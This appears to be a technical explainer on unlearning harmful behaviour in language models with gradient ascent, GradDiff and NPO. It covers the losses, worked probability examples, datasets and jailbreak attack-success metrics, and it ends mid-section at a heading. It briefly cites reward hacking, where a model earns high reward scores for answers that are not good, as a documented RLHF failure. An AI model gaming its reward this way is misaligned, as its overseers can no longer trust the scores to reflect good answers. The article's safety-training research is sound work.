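# Unlearning harmful behaviour in language models with gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO

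## Aligning a model with examples of what it should not say

Preference alignment trains a language model to give answers that people judge better, for instance more harmless or more helpful. Most methods need examples of good answers, either alone or alongside worse ones. A smaller group uses only bad answers. For these methods, developers collect negative examples, each a prompt paired with an answer the model should not give, and train the model to make those answers less likely.

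The losses for this kind of training come from machine unlearning, which began with the problem of deleting particular data from a trained model. Three recur in the research. Gradient ascent (GA) raises the model's prediction loss on the bad answers. Gradient difference (GradDiff) does the same while also training the model as usual on ordinary examples. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) changes the model in the same direction as GA, but its updates shrink as the bad answer becomes unlikely. Each is a small change to a loss that developers already use.

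### Probability, loss and a gradient step

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the answer so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product over its positions:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

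Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_{<t}$ for the answer tokens before position $t$. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.09.

The prediction loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L(\theta)=-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

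The loss is about 2.4 for the three-token answer. It would be zero if the model gave the answer with certainty, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ points in the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest. Ordinary training steps in the opposite direction, $\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\nabla_\theta L$, which makes the answer slightly more likely. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Gradient ascent replaces the minus sign with a plus.

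The probabilities at each position add up to one, so a training step that lowers the probability of one token must raise the probability of others, and a loss computed only on the unwanted answer does not determine which. Every answer also depends on the same parameters, so a training step on one prompt shifts the answers to prompts that never appeared in the data. Training on negative examples relies on this spillover to reach new harmful prompts, but the spillover can also damage unrelated answers.

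### RLHF and DPO

The classic way to align a model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it in three stages to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT.

The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning. They had contractors write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, then trained GPT-3 on those answers with the ordinary prediction loss.

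Next came the reward model. For a set of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers each, most of them sampled from the fine-tuned model. The researchers then trained a second network to give any prompt and answer a single number $r(x,y)$, with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the contractor preferred, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the difference between two scores fixes how likely a person is to prefer one answer. Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. The labels themselves are noisy: the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

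In the last stage the model generates answers to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the parameters. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected, lowers that of the others, and limits how far one update can go. Leaving aside an optional term for ordinary text, the quantity it maximises is

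$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the current model has moved from it, and is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers sampled from the current model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly moving away is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

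RLHF works, but it is computationally demanding because it involves several large models and generates text during training. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as "fiddly" and lists reward hacking (high scores for answers that are not good) among its documented failures. RLHF is also no longer all there is to alignment work. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one component of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

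Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. The best possible model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that everything adds up to one. Solving that for the reward gives

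$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\rho^*(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $\rho^*(x,y)$ is the best model's probability for the answer divided by the reference model's.

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

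$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, whose entries each hold a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The ratio $\rho_\theta(x,y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ compares the current probability of an answer with its probability under the reference model, so its logarithm is positive if the answer has become more likely since training began. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, as in the PPO objective, and $\sigma$ is the same function as before. At the start of training, both ratios equal 1 and every pair contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69, to the loss. The loss falls as the preferred answer's ratio rises relative to the rejected answer's.

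Each DPO gradient step raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, scaling both changes by the same weight. This weight starts at one half and shrinks towards zero once the model orders the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without it the model could degenerate. NPO is DPO without the $y_w$ term, and it keeps a similar weight.

### From deleting data to unlearning a behaviour

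Machine unlearning was developed for a different problem. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data deleted, and a trained model may have memorised some of it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, credit Cao and Yang (2015) with proposing the field. They describe a developer who has trained a model on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and must now remove the influence of one part of it, the forget set $\mathcal{D}_F$. The rest is the retain set $\mathcal{D}_R$. The ideal outcome is the retrained model, which the developer would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone.

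This standard is unusually clear because whatever the retrained model answers about a deleted person is also the right answer for the unlearned model, even if it is factually wrong. Retraining a large language model is far too expensive to do routinely, so researchers look for a short round of fine-tuning that produces a model close to the retrained one.

Unlearning a behaviour uses the loss functions of machine unlearning but not most of its definition. In *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023), the forget set pairs harmful prompts with answers that comply. The prompts need not come from the model's training data, and the model need not have produced the answers. The pairs are examples of harmfulness in general, so training succeeds only if the model also stops giving harmful answers to prompts outside the forget set, including paraphrases. Unlearning a person's records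 has nearly the opposite aim, which is to change the model as narrowly as possible. The retain set is similarly flexible and can hold any benign prompts with ordinary answers, whether a person or a model wrote them.

A retrained model is also much less useful as a standard of comparison here, because nobody can list all the web text from which a model learned its harmful answers, let alone train again without it. Yao and colleagues therefore compare the unlearned model's answers to ordinary prompts with those of the original model, and judge its answers to harmful prompts by whether they are harmful.

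In *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) set up experiments in which unlearning can be compared with retraining. They fine-tune a model on a mixture of good and bad answers, mark some of the bad ones as the forget set (65% of them in the harmlessness experiments), and retrain a comparison model on the mixture without that set. They call the comparison model the "gold standard" for full unlearning, but it is a standard only for deletion. It has still learned from the remaining bad answers and from the base model's earlier training, and by one count the retrained Llama 2 still gave harmful answers to 60% of the test prompts. An unlearned model that only matches it has therefore not achieved much for alignment.

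### The case for using only bad answers

Yao and colleagues argue for unlearning partly because negative examples are cheaper to collect than good answers, which often require paid writers. Developers can get negative examples from user reports or by red teaming, which means deliberately prompting a model until it misbehaves. Software can do much of the collecting, because a model that nobody has aligned yet readily produces bad answers. Training takes about as much computation as light fine-tuning, and in their own comparison it took about 2% of the computing time of a full RLHF run.

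"Large Language Model Unlearning" argues that a developer short of money and computing power should stop harmful answers before working on good ones, because one harmful answer can destroy the trust built by hundreds of decent ones. On this view, even a nonsensical reply to a harmful prompt is better than a harmful one. RLHF does not necessarily put preventing harm first. When a user's request was potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness in the training data, and asked their labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

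The cost argument for negative examples is strong when the alternative is the first stage of RLHF, where people write thousands of answers by hand, but weaker when the alternative is DPO. A preference pair can consist of two answers sampled from a model and one judgement about which is better, and Rafailov and colleagues note that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Negative examples also require someone to judge that they are negative, so the saving over DPO is roughly the second answer in each pair. That saving may be small when a public dataset already supplies the second answer.

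Yao and colleagues list as a further advantage that unlearning works especially well when the developer knows which training samples cause the misbehaviour. This advantage applies more to copyrighted books than to harmfulness, because developers rarely know which samples make a model harmful.

Yao and colleagues write that a developer who has only harmful prompts and harmful answers has no information about what a desirable reply looks like, and can at best hope that the harmful replies stop. A polite refusal, a helpful redirection and a string of blank spaces all meet that goal equally well. Anything that favours the refusal has to come from outside the forget set, for example from the retain set, an added loss term or behaviour the model already had.

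### Datasets and measures

Most of the evidence on alignment by unlearning comes from two datasets. PKU-SafeRLHF contains harmful prompts with answers that annotators have compared and labelled for safety. Yao and colleagues use its harmful question-and-answer pairs as their forget set, and Feng and colleagues use it, under the name SafeRLHF, to test harmlessness. They test helpfulness on UltraFeedback, a larger collection of prompts with better and worse answers. "Negative" has a different meaning in UltraFeedback, where a negative example is an answer that lost a comparison and may be harmless.

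The **harmful rate** is the share of answers to harmful prompts that a classifier labels harmful. Yao and colleagues use a moderation model that they expect to be accurate because it was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, but the forget set comes from the same dataset, so the classifier may miss the same kinds of harm that the forget set does. They compute the rate on 200 prompts from the forget set and 200 unseen prompts. The unseen prompts are the better test of whether the model has unlearned the harmful concept.

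The **attack success rate** (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts counted as having drawn a harmful answer. Feng and colleagues report four versions. ASR-Keyword searches the answer for 29 phrases, among them "I'm sorry", "As an AI", "I cannot" and "unethical", and counts the attack as a success if none appears. They don't state the rules for the other three, ASR-Answer, ASR-Useful and ASR-Summary, but the first two appear, from their names, to measure whether the reply answers the request and whether it would be useful. The score depends heavily on the version used. Before any unlearning, their Llama 2 model scores 93% on ASR-Keyword, 84% on ASR-Answer, 81% on ASR-Summary and 16% on ASR-Useful.

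These measures differ on gibberish, which gradient ascent often produces. A moderation classifier will usually label a row of blank spaces harmless, but the keyword rule counts it as a successful attack because it contains no refusal. When a harmful answer opens with "I'm sorry", the classifier will usually flag it, but the keyword rule counts it as a refusal.

A **reward score** is the number a reward model gives an answer, with higher scores for answers judged better. The zero point is arbitrary because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so a negative score does not necessarily mean the answer is bad. Scores from different reward models are not comparable. Yao and colleagues use a small model from the OpenAssistant project to score answers to ordinary factual questions, while Feng and colleagues use Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, so a score of −4 in one paper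 is not equivalent to −4 in the other.

The **win rate** is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed opponent's. For InstructGPT, the judges were human labellers. Feng and colleagues report both a win rate against GPT-4 and a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

**Perplexity** measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average prediction loss per token, so the three-token answer above has a perplexity of about 2.2. A lower perplexity usually means more fluent text, but endless repetition also scores low because it is easy to predict. Yao and colleagues call perplexity "fluency" and report "NM" (not meaningful) instead of a number when more than 80% of the generated text repeats a single character. Some of their values are below 1, which is impossible for a perplexity,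 so they probably reported its logarithm.

**Diversity** is the share of distinct tokens in a text. It detects the repetition that perplexity misses, since a page of blank spaces scores close to zero, but random strings can score as high as good prose.

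## Gradient ascent on harmful answers

Gradient ascent is the simplest of the three losses. It is the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set with its sign reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_F}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The average is over the forget set $\mathcal{D}_F$. The loss doesn't require a reference model or a second answer for comparison. Yao and colleagues compute the loss only on the answer's tokens because they found this much more effective than including the prompt.

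### Where the loss came from

Training a language model against unwanted text predates language model unlearning. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop models from repeating themselves. When their standard model always picked the most likely next token, 43% of the short token sequences in its output were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Alongside ordinary training, they therefore minimised an "unlikelihood" loss for tokens that had already appeared in the context:

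$$-\log\big(1-p(c)\big)$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability of the unwanted token $c$.

The unlikelihood loss and gradient ascent both make $c$ less likely, but they behave differently once $c$ is rare. A language model gives each token a raw score, or logit, $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. If a training step of size 1 acts directly on the logits, the unlikelihood loss lowers the logit of $c$ by $p(c)$, and gradient ascent lowers it by $1-p(c)$. The two reductions are equal when $p(c)$ is 0.5. When $p(c)$ is 0.01, the unlikelihood loss lowers the logit by 0.01 and gradient ascent lowers it by 0.99. The unlikelihood loss also has a minimum of zero, which it approaches as $p(c)$ approaches zero. Welleck and colleagues mention a related method, the "negative training" of He and Glass (2019), which already targeted behaviour by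 discouraging generic and malicious replies in dialogue models.

In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) used gradient ascent to make language models forget memorised passages of training text, such as personal information. They simply negated the training loss on those passages. The usual justification is that training lowered the loss on this text, so raising it again should roughly undo the training. That reasoning doesn't apply to a forget set of harmful answers, which may never have been in the training data. For alignment, the only argument for gradient ascent is its direct effect of making the listed answers less likely.

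### One step by hand

Suppose a model has only four possible answers to a harmful prompt: harmful answer A with probability 0.50, harmful answer B with 0.30, a refusal with 0.15 and gibberish with 0.05. The forget set contains only A. The derivative of $\log p_A$ is $1-p_A$ with respect to A's logit and $-p_i$ with respect to the logit of any other answer $i$. A gradient ascent step of size 1 on the logits therefore lowers A's logit by 0.50 and raises the logits of B, the refusal and gibberish by 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, respectively.

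To find the new probabilities, multiply each old one by $e$ raised to the change in its logit:

$$0.50\,e^{-0.50}=0.303,\quad 0.30\,e^{0.30}=0.405,\quad 0.15\,e^{0.15}=0.174,\quad 0.05\,e^{0.05}=0.053$$

These add up to 0.935, and dividing by that total gives about 0.32, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.06.

The probability of A has fallen by about 0.18, and roughly three quarters of that has gone to B, the other harmful answer. Each alternative's logit rises by an amount equal to its current probability, so the most likely alternative gains the most, even relative to its starting probability. B's probability grows by 44%, the refusal's by 24% and gibberish's by 12%. The total probability of a harmful answer has fallen only from 0.80 to 0.76.

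Further steps of the same kind make things worse:

| Steps | Harmful A | Harmful B | Refusal | Gibberish | Either harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

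After five steps, the probability of A is close to zero, but the model is more likely to give a harmful answer than it was at the start. The probability of a refusal rose slightly at first, then fell below its starting value.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the "squeezing effect". They analyse a classifier in which training changes only the last layer, which gives the same logit update as the example above. They prove that pushing down one option always lowers its probability and always raises that of the most likely other option. The remaining options may rise or fall. They tend to fall if the probabilities are already concentrated on a few options, and they fall further if the option being pushed down was unlikely to begin with. In a simulation with 50 options, pushing down one with a probability of about 0.00001 raised the top option and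 lowered all the others, including several that had been fairly likely.

This matters for alignment because the harmful answers in a public dataset usually come from other models or from people. The model in training may already assign very low probability to those exact wordings, which is when the squeeze is strongest.

Yao and colleagues give the example of a prompt about hurting people, after which "Gun", "Poison" and "Fire" are all likely next tokens. They argue that moving against the gradient on harmful tokens is "almost guaranteed" to prevent harmful answers. This applies only to tokens in the forget set, so lowering the probability of "Gun" alone would mostly raise the probability of "Poison".

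A broad forget set helps. If each step in the four-answer example splits its push equally between A and B, the refusal becomes the most likely answer after six steps. The probability moves to the likeliest answer that the forget set leaves out. That could be a refusal if the model already refuses sometimes, but in a model with no safety training it is more likely to be another harmful answer, since no dataset can include them all.

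Ren and Sutherland also looked for the effect in real language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters during DPO training. Over eight epochs (passes through the data), the log-probability of the text formed by taking the most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63, while almost every other response they tracked became less likely. This is indirect evidence about gradient ascent alone, because DPO also trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives more direct evidence by tracking log-probabilities during gradient ascent. Probability first moves to likely responses that are close in meaning to the forgotten text, and later the probability of those responses collapses too.

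*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, makes the stronger claim that suppressing an answer completely must move some of its probability to answers with the same meaning, because softmax can only displace probability. The probability does have to go to other answers, since the total must stay at one. Whether those answers have the same meaning depends on which alternatives are likely and which of them the forget set covers, as the version of the example with both harmful answers shows.

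### Why real models produce gibberish

Gibberish never rises above 6% in the example, but real models trained this way often produce mostly gibberish. The example leaves out the parameters that a real model shares between tokens and between prompts. It has only one prompt, and each of the four answers has its own logit.

Ren and Sutherland's analysis includes this sharing. For a small gradient ascent step on a single-token answer $y$ to prompt $x_u$, the log-probabilities of all possible answers to another prompt $x_o$ change by approximately

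$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx\eta\,A(x_o)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x_u)-e_y\big)$$

The last factor is the push on the logits from the example (−0.50, +0.30, +0.15, +0.05), where $e_y$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 at the unwanted answer. $K$ measures how similarly the two prompts' logits depend on the model's parameters. $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. In the four-answer example, $K$ is the identity for the harmful prompt and zero for every other prompt. In a real model, $K$ is large for prompts the network processes similarly, and a harmful question shares its grammar and question-and-answer format with harmless ones.

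For longer answers, the loss sums the same formula over all the tokens. Most of the tokens in a harmful answer are ordinary words and punctuation, and the gradient ascent loss penalises "the" in the same way as the name of a poison. Penalising these ordinary tokens changes parameters that the model uses to write any English sentence. After enough updates, the most likely continuation may be something that rarely occurs in the forget set, such as a run of spaces.

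Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, measured how unlearning spills over to data the model should keep. They trained Llama 2 7B to forget 5% of TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. At each step they took the dot product of two gradients, one from the unlearning loss and the other from the prediction loss on some test data. A negative value means the step makes the model worse on that data. The value fell to about −350,000 for the forget data, as intended, but it followed a similar course and scale for the data the model was meant to keep.

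The largest effects were in the network's early layers, which Wang and colleagues associate with general knowledge. Most of the damage came between steps 20 and 40 of about 60. Later steps did less damage but did not reverse the earlier damage.

### A loss with no floor

Ordinary training slows down as it succeeds, because the gradient on the correct answer's logit has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the answer's probability, and this shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches one. The prediction loss also cannot fall below zero. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of the gradient, so $p$ falls and the gradient grows. In the five steps of the example, the size of the gradient on A's logit rises from 0.50 to 0.68, 0.85, 0.96 and 0.99, and it stays close to 1 after that. The loss, $\log p$, tends to minus infinity as $p$ tends to zero, so there is no minimum at which training could settle.

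Zhang and colleagues trace the consequences in a linear classifier. The classifier has a list of weights $\theta_l$ for each label $l$ and scores an input $x$ by the product $\theta_l\cdot x$, which softmax turns into a probability. If $l$ is the label to be unlearned, the gradient of the gradient ascent loss with respect to its weights is

$$\nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=(1-p_l)\,x\approx x\quad\text{when } p_l\approx 0$$

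Each further step therefore subtracts about $\eta x$ from the weights and lowers the score by about $\eta\lVert x\rVert^2$, even though the classifier stopped predicting the label many steps earlier. A thousand steps lower the score about a thousand times as much as one step.

For linear classifiers with two labels, gradient ascent provably moves the model away from its starting point in direct proportion to the number of steps, if there are no more forget examples than weights and the examples barely overlap. With NPO, the distance grows only logarithmically. A language model has far more weights than forget examples, but it is not a linear classifier, and harmful answers overlap in much of their wording. The theorem therefore explains why gradient ascent does not slow down on its own, but it cannot be used to predict when a particular model will break down.

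Wang and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis by writing the gradient in terms of probabilities. Since the derivative of $\log p$ is the derivative of $p$ divided by $p$, gradient ascent weights each token by $1/p$, so a token that the model has already unlearned gets a very large weight. This is consistent with the steady push in the linear classifier. With softmax, the derivative of $p$ with respect to the token's logit is $p(1-p)$, which shrinks as the token becomes rare, and the factor $1/p$ cancels the shrinkage. When Wang and colleagues multiplied each token's loss by a power of its own probability, the damage to other data became much smaller than the effect on the forget data. This supports the view that pushing on already unlikely tokens causes most of the damage.

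Zhang and colleagues saw what they call **catastrophic collapse** when they ran gradient ascent by itself on TOFU with Llama 2 7B Chat. The model's general ability quickly dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish. Forgetting also got worse by their measure, which tests whether the unlearned model is statistically distinguishable from the retrained model. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, the forgetting score peaked at the sixth step and then fell sharply. It never reached their threshold for meaningful forgetting when the task was to forget 5% or 10%.

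The worse score for forgetting matters little when unlearning harmful behaviour, because the goal is not to match the retrained model. The loss of general ability is as serious for alignment as it is for data deletion.

### Trials on harmful answers

Yao and colleagues tried gradient ascent on OPT-1.3B without any protection for ordinary answers. They took the forget set from PKU-SafeRLHF and the ordinary prompts from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions.

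After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful samples had risen to about 60. If that is an average per token, as the size of the rise suggests, the model was giving a typical token of the answers in those samples a probability of about $10^{-26}$. It still gave harmful answers to harmful prompts, including crude insults. After about 1,000 batches, it stopped giving harmful answers and replied to the same prompts with only whitespace.

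By then, ordinary prompts also produced nonsense. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, one model printed an answer heading over and over. A question about obesity produced a garbled statement about the population of China. Yao and colleagues print only three such replies and don't show the original model's answers for comparison. A model this small makes factual mistakes anyway, but that is a weaker explanation for the repeated heading.

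The squeezing effect probably explains the 200-batch result. The loss measures only the listed answers, and as their probability falls towards zero, it can shift to other harmful answers. The order of events also matches the two phases in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, where related answers come first and collapse follows. This remains an inference because Yao and colleagues did not track where the probability went.

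They were aware that researchers regard gradient ascent as a coarse method, and they reply that large language models have enough capacity to tolerate updates that would wreck a small classifier. The best evidence for this comes from Jang and colleagues, who made three sizes of the GPT-Neo model forget 32 memorised passages at once:

| Parameters | Accuracy on nine language tasks | Score on four dialogue tasks | Passes over the forget set |
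|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 | 17.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 | 10.8 |

The largest model lost almost nothing and needed the fewest passes. The middle model kept its accuracy on the language tasks, which are mostly multiple-choice, but lost about a quarter of its dialogue score. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss damage to the text a model writes.

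Jang and colleagues' runs were very short. They put all 32 passages into each batch, so each pass was a single update, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model received about 14 updates. Yao and colleagues gave a model of the same size about 1,000. The batches and data differ, so the counts are only roughly comparable, but Jang and colleagues clearly stopped much earlier. They stopped once the model could reproduce the passages no better than text it had never seen. At that point the 1.3-billion-parameter model still predicted 30% of the passages' next tokens correctly, down from 92%. It was still far from the point where the listed answers have a probability of practically zero and each update only moves the model further from where it started.

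Larger models can absorb a short run of gradient ascent better, but a long run can still damage them. When Jang and colleagues increased the forget set to 128 passages at once, all three models deteriorated substantially. Splitting the same passages into four groups of 32 and unlearning each group in turn avoided almost all of the loss. The model that collapsed in Zhang and colleagues' experiments has 7 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the largest GPT-Neo in the comparison.

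The loss of accuracy also depends on the kind of text the model forgets. In another test on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with ten passes over eight passages, forgetting company emails lowered average accuracy on the language tasks by 0.4 points, while forgetting the background sections of patents lowered it by 4.5. Jang and colleagues observe that forgetting text with a rigid structure, such as code or lists of email addresses, tends to lower accuracy less than forgetting ordinary prose. Harmful answers are mostly ordinary prose, so forgetting them probably causes a relatively large drop.

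Stopping early is the obvious remedy, but it is hard to time because, as Zhang and colleagues found, the best moment varies from task to task with no clear pattern. Harmful behaviour also has no natural stopping rule like the one for memorised passages, because the model has to change its answers to prompts outside the forget set. A rule based on the loss would have stopped Yao and colleagues' run while the model was still giving harmful answers.

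They concluded the opposite from their trials and kept training for three to five times as many batches after the loss had risen sharply. To keep the model usable for that long, they added a term that keeps its answers to ordinary prompts close to the original model's. The "GA" results in their main comparison include this term, so they do not show the effect of gradient ascent alone.

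## GradDiff and other ways to protect good behaviour

Nothing in the gradient ascent loss favours ordinary answers, so most later methods add a second term that does. Let $L_F$ be the average prediction loss on the forget set and $L_R$ the average prediction loss on the retain set. GradDiff minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}}(\theta)=-L_F(\theta)+\lambda L_R(\theta)$$

The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the retain set counts. Training is plain gradient ascent when $\lambda=0$ and close to ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set when $\lambda$ is very large.

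### Where the loss came from

Researchers usually credit GradDiff to Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, but that paper does not contain the loss. It is about an agent that learns tasks one after another and must later erase some of them without a trace. Its method trains a separate temporary network for each task that a user may want erased, and deletes that network on request. Liu and colleagues also criticise an earlier method for making the model as wrong as possible on the removed data, because unusually bad predictions reveal that the model once knew the task. Gradient ascent has the same fault, though it matters little for alignment.

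The paper describes rehearsal, in which a model keeps training on stored examples of old tasks while it learns a new one. GradDiff's second term is a form of rehearsal.

The combination of ascent and ordinary training is older than the paper. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019) uses it as a baseline for image classifiers under the name "Negative Gradient". *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) calls it NegGrad+ and finds that it forgets strongly but leaves the model less accurate on test images than its own method does.

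The standard version for language models comes from Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, the benchmark of invented authors. They call the loss "Gradient Difference" and weight both terms equally ($\lambda=1$). They draw one random retain example for every forget example, so that compute scales with the size of the forget set. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the "de facto testbed" for language model unlearning. Maini and colleagues deliberately excluded the unlearning of bad behaviour from TOFU because they consider alignment a separate field. Much of the evidence on GradDiff is therefore about forgetting facts, and it applies to harmful answers only by analogy.

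### Protecting outputs or parameters

The retain loss is one of several possible protective terms. A common alternative keeps the model's outputs close to those of the original model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_R}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

At each position in a retain answer, the KL term compares the probabilities that the original model and the model being trained give to every possible next token. The retain loss depends only on the probability of the token that appears in the data. If the original model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "The" 0.3, and the data has "Paris", the retain loss pushes the probability of "Paris" towards 1, while the KL term keeps both probabilities near their original values. The retain loss can therefore change ordinary answers, for better or worse, whereas the KL term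 preserves them, including their faults. The KL term also requires running the original model on every retain example.

This KL penalty averages over the original model's probabilities, unlike the one in RLHF, so it is large wherever the current model gives low probability to something that was likely under the original. Yao and colleagues chose this direction because it forces the unlearned model to keep giving probability to everything the original could produce.

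A third option, which needs no retain data, is to penalise changes to the parameters with a term such as $\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$, where $\theta_0$ are the original parameters. Feng and colleagues include this penalty in their general unlearning objective, and argue that the retain loss and the KL term are essentially parameter penalties too. For the KL term this is nearly right when the change $\Delta=\theta-\theta_0$ is small, because the term is then approximately $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$, where the matrix $F$ measures how strongly each direction of change affects the outputs on the retain prompts. The plain penalty treats all directions alike, so it restrains changes that would damage responses to prompts missing from the retain set, which the KL term may ignore, but it restrains useful changes just as much.

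The parameter penalty also gives gradient ascent a stopping point. In the linear classifier from the previous section, once the unwanted label is very unlikely, the ascent loss falls in proportion to the distance the weights have moved. The penalty grows with the square of that distance, so the weights settle $\lVert x\rVert/2\lambda$ from where they started. Neither a retain loss nor a KL term guarantees this, since the model may be able to keep lowering the probability of the forgotten answers forever without affecting the retained ones.

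Little direct evidence shows which kind of protection is best. Liu and colleagues describe rehearsal as the more effective approach in continual learning. In their image tests, rehearsal averaged 62% accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 45% for a well-known parameter penalty, but the penalty did slightly better on scrambled handwritten digits (94% against 92%).

A stricter measure is to freeze some of the parameters. *SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) scores the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers by how much they contribute to the forget-set answers, then runs GradDiff on only the high-scoring neurons and the attention layers. On TOFU, a Llama 2 7B trained this way answered 78% of the retained questions correctly, compared with 72% when the same optimiser could change every neuron. But it still answered 20% of the forgotten questions, compared with 10%, so part of the gain came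 from forgetting less.

### One name for several losses

A method's name often leaves out its protective term. In Yao and colleagues' results, "GA" includes the KL term, with a weight of 1. Maini and colleagues, however, use "Gradient Ascent" for the plain loss, as does *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), which treats KL as a separate addition. Feng and colleagues' general objective adds a parameter penalty to gradient ascent, although their appendix also uses "gradient ascent" for the loss alone.

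The name "GradDiff" is also used inconsistently. Feng and colleagues credit the method jointly to Liu and colleagues, who never state it, and to Yao and colleagues, who protect ordinary answers with KL. In the older literature, *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) uses "NegGrad" for ascent alone, while *Instance-Level Difficulty* (2024) uses it as shorthand for NegGrad+. A gap between "GA" and "GradDiff" in a results table may therefore reflect two kinds of protection, and only the formulas reliably show which methods were compared.

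### When the retain term is too weak

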